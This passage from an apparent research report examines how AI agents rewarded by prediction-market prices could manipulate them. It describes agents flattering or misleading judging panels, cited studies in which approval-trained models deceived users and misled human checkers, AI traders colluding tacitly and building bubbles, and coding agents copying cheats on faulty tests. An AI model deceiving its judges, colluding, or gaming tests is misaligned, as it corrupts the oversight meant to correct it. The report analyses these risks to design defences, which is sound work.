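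Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the late orders were innocent hedging by market makers, who might buy bitcoin to offset contracts they had sold. First, a contract with one side at 90% or more barely responds to bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to hedge, but late orders overturned about a third of these near-certain results. Second, hedgers would have bought gradually through the five minutes, not all at the end.

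### Disputed rulings on Polymarket

Most Polymarket contracts depend on events in the world, so somebody has to decide what happened. Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate blockchain system, for this. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless anyone challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals, and holders of UMA's token then vote on the disputed ones in secret. They reveal their votes afterwards and lose money if they voted for the wrong answer.

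In practice, an answer counts as wrong if it loses the vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, points out that voters therefore have reason to agree with the majority, whatever they think happened. This usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to agree on, but it can fail if a large holder reveals a different choice early. The survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to decide a dispute.

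UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to win a vote should cost more than anyone could gain. That depends on how much money is at stake, and the sums are now large. In June 2026, the outcome of a $345m market depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders had half the voting power. An attacker may only need to persuade a few holders, without buying any tokens. If a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attack is cheaper.

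Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. The Wall Street Journal found in May 2026 that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the result. The Defiant (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed markets so far that year, more than in all of 2025.

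Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate of conflicts. Of 50 randomly sampled disputes, 36 involved voters with active bets on the market they were deciding, and those voters always voted in line with their bets. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since 36 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%. The two newspapers probably covered different periods or linked wallets to voters in different ways.

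Matching votes and bets don't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely reads a contract as "no" will bet and vote that way. But Chakraborty and Das's model predicts this pattern, and the votes alone don't show whether a voter is sincere or self-interested. Secret ballots don't fully help either. In one market Barron's examined, the price seemed to move because someone with about 10% of the vote announced their choice on Discord, a chat service.

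A panel that judges an AI agent's plans also relies on vague wording, even if its judges aren't anonymous and their votes aren't for sale. Whether a plan was good is at least as open to interpretation as whether a peace is permanent, and this gives judges more room to favour whoever has tried to influence them.

### Pressure on people whose reports settle a contract

Some contracts settle according to what one organisation or reporter publishes. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, maintains a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle bets. In November 2025 the institute said that somebody had edited the map without authorisation. 404 Media reported that the edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad just before a contract on the town settled, and that it disappeared soon afterwards.

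In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, wrote that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed his report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground in Israel. Their bets depended on whether air defences had intercepted the missile.

Political candidates have even more control over the event. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Kalshi banned and fined a handful of candidates in April for betting on themselves.

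These individual incidents are little evidence of how often such pressure occurs or succeeds, but they do show that people with money at stake will seek out whoever decides the result. When a panel decides, the agent may be able to contact its few named members.

### Persuading a panel

An agent can influence a panel without threats or bribes. It can hide the weaknesses in its plan, flatter the judges, give them misleading background, or suggest sympathetic people for the panel. Suppose five judges vote independently and a majority decides. A 0.60 chance of approval then means that each judge has about a 55% chance of voting yes. Winning over one judge raises the chance of approval to 0.76, which is worth $8 to an agent with a *w* of $50.

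Expert traders can't correct the price when an agent misleads the panel that settles the market, because they have to bet on the verdict they expect, even if they think it will be wrong. So even before the panel decides, the market rewards the agent for whatever traders expect will mislead the panel.

Judges who see the price may also treat it as evidence. If the panel is undecided in a third of cases and approves those plans with a probability equal to the price, each one-point rise in the price raises the true chance of approval by a third of a point. By the earlier formula for self-fulfilling prices, this cuts the cost of a small push to the price by two thirds.

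#### Models trained on people's approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. A booking assistant, for example, said that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

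The researchers tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, and the reward came directly from them, not through a market. A market price would weaken the effect if the agent didn't know who would be judging, because traders would price in only a small chance of drawing a susceptible judge. If the agent knew who was on the panel, it could tailor its approach to the most susceptible member, as these models did.

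Human judges are also easy to mislead when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, without instructing them to mislead anyone, and then gave people three to ten minutes to check the models' answers. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming tasks.

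*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The participants were discussing politics and had no duty to judge anything, so a careful panel might be harder to persuade. But an agent that can talk to its judges has the same opportunity to persuade them through conversation.

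#### Rewards that depend on changing standards

The agent might also change what the judges want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this by letting the reward depend on a person's current preferences, $\theta_t$. Ordinary training then maximises

$$\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the AI's action. The AI can increase this sum by doing what the person wants, or by changing $\theta_t$ so that the person wants something easier to provide. If an agent convinces the panel that safety checks hardly matter, a careless plan gets a higher score though nothing about it has improved.

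One response is to score the agent by the standards the judges held before they met it. The agent then gains nothing by changing those standards, but the score also leaves out anything worthwhile the judges learned, such as that one of their safety concerns rested on a mistake. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either leaves the AI with some reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be of much use.

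### Defences at settlement

#### Late and secret panels

The designer can draw the judges at random from a large pool after the agent has finished its work. Suppose the agent has already won over two people in a pool of 100. A five-person panel will include at least one of them about 10% of the time, so the agent's effort raises the average chance of approval by 1.6 points, compared with 16 points if it knew that one of them would serve. Keeping the judges' names secret until the ruling also protects them from traders.

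This stops the agent from targeting individuals, but it doesn't help against a misleading plan that would fool most of the pool.

An AI judge would be immune to death threats and wouldn't own contracts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* discusses using language models for routine settlements and leaving ambiguous ones to people. Verdicts on plans would often be ambiguous, though, so people would still make many of them. An agent with a copy of the AI judge could also try thousands of versions of its plan and submit whichever scored best.

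#### Judges who can't see prices

Hiding the price is less of a drawback here than it was with the funder, because the panel's job is to give traders an independent judgment to predict. The designer would have to run the market privately or keep the judges away from it for six months. The judges should also avoid the traders' discussions, which could reveal the price.

#### Longer waits before the verdict

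The fifteen-minute bitcoin contract was harder to manipulate partly because ordinary trading had longer to decide the result. Similarly, a panel that rules after two years could rely more on the plan's effects and less on the agent's description of it. But the agent would also have longer to influence the judges, so this defence depends on drawing them late. Traders would also have to tie up their money for longer.

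Averaging helped against brief pushes on bitcoin's price, but averaging several rulings by the same judge would achieve little, because a judge who has come to like the agent will probably still like it a week later.

#### Audits

The designer can send a random sample of plans to a second panel with more time and expertise. Suppose the agent's text misleads ordinary judges into approving the plan 80% of the time, while careful auditors would approve it only 30% of the time. If auditors replace the ordinary panel in 5% of cases, the correct price is

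$$0.95(0.80)+0.05(0.30)=0.775$$

so the audits barely reduce the agent's reward. If the designer instead drops the ordinary panel, audits 5% of the plans and refunds trades on the rest, the price should be 0.30. The same number of audits now removes the whole benefit of misleading ordinary judges.

As before, the refunds make it cheaper to push the price by trading, here by a factor of twenty. The designer can avoid this by giving no refunds and instead paying $20 on each winning contract for an audited plan. That fix depends on the auditors, whom a capable agent may also learn to mislead.

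Fines are harder to get right. If an agent gains $8 by winning over a judge and faces a 5% chance of an audit that always catches it, the fine must exceed $160 ($8 ÷ 0.05) to outweigh the gain. Training on rare, large penalties takes a lot of data and may teach the agent to hide its influence better, as some of the filters did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

#### Bars on trading

Banning judges from trading directly addresses the problem in Chakraborty and Das's model, and a company that knows who its judges are could enforce the ban. It would be much harder to enforce on Polymarket, where traders can use several anonymous wallets and the ban would affect at least 60% of UMA's active voters.

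Barring the agent from trading matters most if its reward is trading profit, because it then gains nothing by changing the verdict unless someone trades on its behalf. If its reward is the price, the ban removes only the $9.15 it would have made by buying contracts after swaying the judges. The agent still receives the other $10 once traders notice what it has done.

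## Collusion among AI traders

In the earlier example with *w* = $50 and *b* = $100, a counter-trader who pushed the price back from 0.70 to 0.60 could expect to make $2.26. But suppose the only other trader who understands the plan is a second agent whose reward also depends on the noon price, with the same *w*. Pushing the price back would earn that agent an expected $2.26 but cost it $5 of reward, so it leaves the price at 0.70.

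### Agents that share an interest

Agents paid from the same price can push it further if they work together. Suppose five agents wrote the plan as a team and each has a *w* of $50. An agent that considers only its own reward stops at 0.70, as before. If all five act as one trader with a *w* of $250, the best price is 0.87:

| What each agent maximises | Noon price | Total trading loss | Average net gain per agent |
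|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.70 | $2.26 | $4.55 |
| The team's total reward | 0.87 | $22.66 | $8.97 |

Each agent would still prefer the others to buy the expensive contracts. Copies of one model may overcome this conflict because they tend to make the same choice when they have the same information. A designer can remove the conflict by training them on the team's total reward.

Agents with separate plans and separate prices can also gain by leaving each other's prices alone. Suppose each of two agents pushes its own plan's price from 0.60 to 0.70, then decides whether to push the other's price back. The table shows one agent's average gain from both markets.

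| This agent's choice | Other agent leaves this agent's price alone | Other agent pushes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the other's price alone | $2.74 | −$2.26 |
| Pushes the other's price back | $5.00 | $0 |

In a single round, an agent always earns $2.26 more by correcting the other's prices than by leaving them alone. But if the agents expect to meet again, each can respond to a correction by correcting the other's prices in every later round. Leaving each other's prices alone is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round stays above about 45%. This would be tacit collusion, in which traders keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

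Similar models can also fail to correct a price without colluding. If they all overrate a plan in the same way, none of their estimates will fall below a price of 0.70, even if that price is too high. Gizmodo's coverage of a Bank of England report describes a related concern that, with a few base models dominating the industry, trading firms could converge on similar strategies.

### A market of learning speculators

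In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning algorithms reach tacit collusion on their own. The algorithms' only reward was trading profit, so the study is related to the panel case but not an example of it.

The market follows Kyle's model, repeated many times, with a new asset in each period and two informed speculators who can't see each other's orders. The market maker tries to avoid both pricing errors and a large holding of its own. Another group, called information-insensitive investors, ignores news and buys when the price is below the asset's usual value and sells when it is above.

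When there are many of these investors, each unit that a speculator buys raises the price by a nearly fixed amount, about 1/500 in the main simulations. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual:

| Speculators' behaviour | Units each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 167 | $0.67 | $55.56 |
| They act as a cartel | 125 | $0.50 | $62.50 |
| One breaks the cartel | 188 and 125 | $0.63 | $70.31 and $46.88 |

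A cartel makes more because its members trade less on what they know, which leaves the price further from the asset's value. But each member can gain in the short run by buying more.

The researchers measured collusion by

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where $\pi$ is the speculators' actual profit, $\pi_N$ is their profit under competition and $\pi_M$ is their profit as a perfect cartel. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, so a high $\Delta$ can still mean a modest amount of money.

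Each speculator used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each order size *x* will eventually earn in each situation *s*. After every trade, it updates one estimate:

$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the next situation. The forgetting rate $\alpha$, normally 0.01, is the weight on the newest result, and $\rho$, normally 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. A speculator mostly chooses orders at random at first, then increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate. The researchers ran each market 1,000 times and continued each run until neither speculator had changed its strategy for a million periods.

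#### Punishment through prices

With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, $\Delta$ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The speculators had learned a price-trigger strategy. Each trades cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, then trades aggressively for a while, which hurts everyone.

To confirm this, Dou and colleagues disturbed markets that had already settled. A random order equal to 0.25% of a typical speculator's order had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5% and 15% both made the two speculators trade more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount. The researchers also forced one speculator to trade more for a single period. It made extra money at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When they hid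 the last price from the speculators, $\Delta$ fell to zero.

While both algorithms are still choosing orders at random, they estimate that aggressive trading earns the most. Once they stop experimenting, both trade aggressively, earn less than expected, and lower their estimates for it. Their estimates for cautious trading after a small price move have hardly changed since the random phase, so these eventually become the highest and both algorithms switch to caution. Cautious orders lead to another small price move and a better profit, which reinforces cautious trading. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate, so an algorithm that breaks the pattern sets off what looks like a punishment, even though neither algorithm reasons about punishment.

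#### Shared learning bias

When noise traders' orders were about as large as the speculators' own, the speculators still earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. Suppose a speculator places a large buy order and noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The price jumps, the speculator loses money, and its estimate of the profit from large orders falls. If the estimate falls far enough, the speculator stops placing large orders, so the estimate is never corrected. After good luck, it keeps placing them until their average results correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect, and the speculators end up placing smaller orders, whose results vary less.

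In this setting, one speculator did not respond when the other was forced to trade more. The same bias also dominated when there were few information-insensitive investors, however much noise trading there was. Dou and colleagues call collusion from this bias "artificial stupidity" and collusion from price triggers "artificial intelligence". Collusion was strongest when noise was very low or very high.

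A better learner can exploit this kind of collusion. The table shows one speculator's $\Delta$ at high noise. A careful learner has a forgetting rate of 0.001, and a careless one 0.1.

| This speculator | Against a careful learner | Against a careless learner |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Careless | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A careful learner always does better than a careless one against the same opponent, but two careless learners do better than two careful ones. Each owner therefore has a reason to switch to a careful learner, which should gradually reduce the collusion. However, when the researchers let the algorithms learn their own forgetting rates, the algorithms could settle on high rates and keep the profits from colluding.

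#### Effect on counter-trading

Collusion would have a modest effect on a manipulated price. If the price is ten points too high, two informed traders who compete as in the example above reduce the error to about 3.3 points. If they collude perfectly, they reduce it to five.

A panel market run by a logarithmic market maker looks more like the price-trigger setting, because few people would trade at random and the market maker, much like the information-insensitive investors, sells as the price rises regardless of why people are buying. But traders in a panel market take turns, so when two of them hold back, a third can take the profit they left.

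### Bubbles that planning agents build together

In their working paper *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three researchers also study speculators that push prices away from an asset's value. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) is based on this paper. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the earlier algorithms only reacted to past results, while the new ones also anticipate how their actions will affect what happens later.

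The new market includes trend followers, who buy after a price has risen, and traders who would push the price back but have limited means. For a simple illustration, suppose each contract moves the price by 0.001, the right price is 0.60, and trend followers buy one contract for every two that speculators buy:

1. Two speculators buy 100 contracts each, taking the price from 0.60 to 0.80 and paying 0.70 on average.
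2. Trend followers buy 100 contracts, taking the price to 0.90.
3. The speculators sell all 200 contracts, taking the price down to 0.70 and receiving 0.80 on average.

Each speculator makes $10, while the trend followers lose $25 once the price returns to 0.60. A speculator that tried this alone with 100 contracts would make $5.

Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), which includes the paper's abstract, identifies two obstacles to such a plan. When the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to break the agreement. In the example, a speculator that sells everything first makes $15, and the other makes $5. A speculator that doesn't join in is also hard to punish, because a large bubble may not appear. The simulated speculators overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a more complicated set of price triggers. They settled on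 creating and exploiting bubbles when trend following was strong.

In Goldstein's example, the asset's value really does rise, and the speculators push the price above its new value, then sell until the price matches it. The price reacts to real news at first, so an observer couldn't easily tell the start of the manipulation from informed trading.

Agents rewarded for a high price at noon would have an easier task. They don't have to sell to collect their reward, and selling before noon would reduce it, so they would be less tempted to sell early. They would also need fewer trend followers, because the reward could make up for losses on their trades.

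### Whether these results carry over

Across the first paper's simulations, the algorithms took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one trade a second. If each period had to wait six months for a panel's verdict, even the shortest run would take ten million years. A firm could train its agents in a simulator instead, but they would then bring behavior learned against simulated opponents to the real market.

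Researchers have had the same argument about algorithms that set prices for goods. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined one well-known Q-learning result in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm. On the other side, Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues as evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice. But collusion is easier among petrol stations than in a market on one plan, because the stations sell the same product every day and can see each other's prices.

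Goldstein argues that results from AI experiments should carry over to real markets better than results from human ones, because an algorithm can't detect that it is in a laboratory. This argument is reasonable for Q-learning, but it doesn't show that the simulated market resembles a real one or that real traders use Q-learning. It is less true of language models, since Gemini 3 Flash seemed to recognise the old human experiment behind the bubble tests described earlier.

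Language models may not need long training to collude, because they have already learned about cartels and price wars from text. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. These prices are stronger evidence of collusion than the share bubbles that Ouyang and Sui observed, in which each model was betting that it could sell before the others. Neither experiment rewarded the models for a high market price.

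### Copying a teammate's cheat

A method of manipulation could also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. Each problem included one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions to report faulty tests and not to write code just to pass them.

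Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and results for other models varied widely. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

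An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still copied them. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record omitted the outcome of the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

The parallel with a price reward is fairly close. If agents can see each other's trades and rewards, the others can learn how to push the price from one agent's success. Until the panel gives its verdict six months later, the record would show that the push worked.

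Vaid's agents copied cheats but didn't collude, since each cheated to pass its own tests and gained nothing from a teammate's success. A programming cheat works no matter how many agents use it, whereas a trading trick usually earns less as others copy it. Agents rewarded according to the same price are an exception, because each extra buyer raises the reward for all of them. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming, so the results don't show how often a trading agent would discover or copy a manipulation.

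### Joint scoring with an outside stake

Payments under Hudson's joint scoring always add up to zero, so if all the forecasters collude, they can't increase their total. A smaller group still can. With three forecasters, two colluders together receive

$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}-s_3$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their own scores and $s_3$ is the outsider's. They gain by steering the decision towards an option that the outsider knows little about.

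If the forecasters also have a stake in the decision, even a group that includes all of them can gain by colluding. In the earlier example, two forecasters both understated the better option, so the worse one was chosen, though either could have gained 0.22 points by telling the truth, worth $22 at $100 per point. Suppose the two are agents that proposed the worse option together, and each gains $50 if the decision maker adopts it. A forecaster who told the truth would gain $22 but lose the $50, so both keep lying.

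The designer can respond by paying more per point. At $300 per point, an agent earns $67 by telling the truth, which is more than the $50 it loses, and the two agents' payments still add up to zero. This works only if each agent is trained on its own reward. If training adds the two rewards together, the score payments cancel out however large they are, leaving the $100 the agents gain from adoption. The identical copies in Hudson's experiments had no such outside stake.

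### Defences against collusion

Using different models makes shared mistakes less likely. It also raises the chance that at least one trader will refuse to join a manipulation, and a single honest trader with enough money can correct a price for everyone. But the models have to differ in more than their settings. When Dou and colleagues gave their two speculators different forgetting rates in a market with little noise trading, the speculators still colluded, with $\Delta$ between about 0.3 and 0.8.

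Separate owners help if they give each trader a separate reward. In the example with five agents, this lowers the price from 0.87 to 0.70. It doesn't prevent tacit collusion, because the simulated speculators colluded even though each was rewarded only for its own profits. Once there were at least four speculators, adding more weakened price-trigger collusion. The paper reports that at high noise, collusion grew with the number of speculators, although its theory predicts the opposite.

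Antitrust law is little help here because, as Dou and colleagues point out, enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the simulated traders had neither. A company running its own market doesn't need to prove intent. It could change its agents' rewards instead, for example by training them only on immediate profit. In the simulations, putting less weight on future profit reduced price-trigger collusion but had little effect on collusion from learning bias.

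Human traders may know things that the algorithms don't. In slides for a talk on this research, Goldstein (2026) reports that early theoretical work suggests people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases. But people who follow trends or trade on price patterns lose money to the colluding algorithms, so adding them could make manipulation more profitable, and the designer instead needs people who will study the plan. In a related model of financial crises, Yang found that AI traders may coordinate on a crisis more effectively than people do, and that more accurate private information may make such coordination less likely.

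The designer can test for price triggers by placing a few random orders and checking the order flow to see whether the agents trade more aggressively in the next round, as Dou and colleagues did. Just looking for suspicious trades isn't enough. The random-order test wouldn't detect learning bias, which produces no such response. To detect that bias, the designer could make one agent trade more heavily in a test market and see whether it earns more, which would mean that all the agents had been holding back. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, propose that financial authorities monitor firms' use of AI and build AI systems of their own.

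The simulated speculators coordinated through the last price and never exchanged messages, so banning messages would not have stopped them. Hiding the last price ended the price-trigger collusion. A designer could similarly collect sealed orders for each plan and hide the results of earlier rounds from agents, but traders would then lose a legitimate source of information. A ban on messages would also block warnings, which in one of Vaid's experiments reduced the number of agents copying a cheat from 54 of 84 to 18. The designer could instead let agents send reports to a human overseer, who can pass on a warning before noon.
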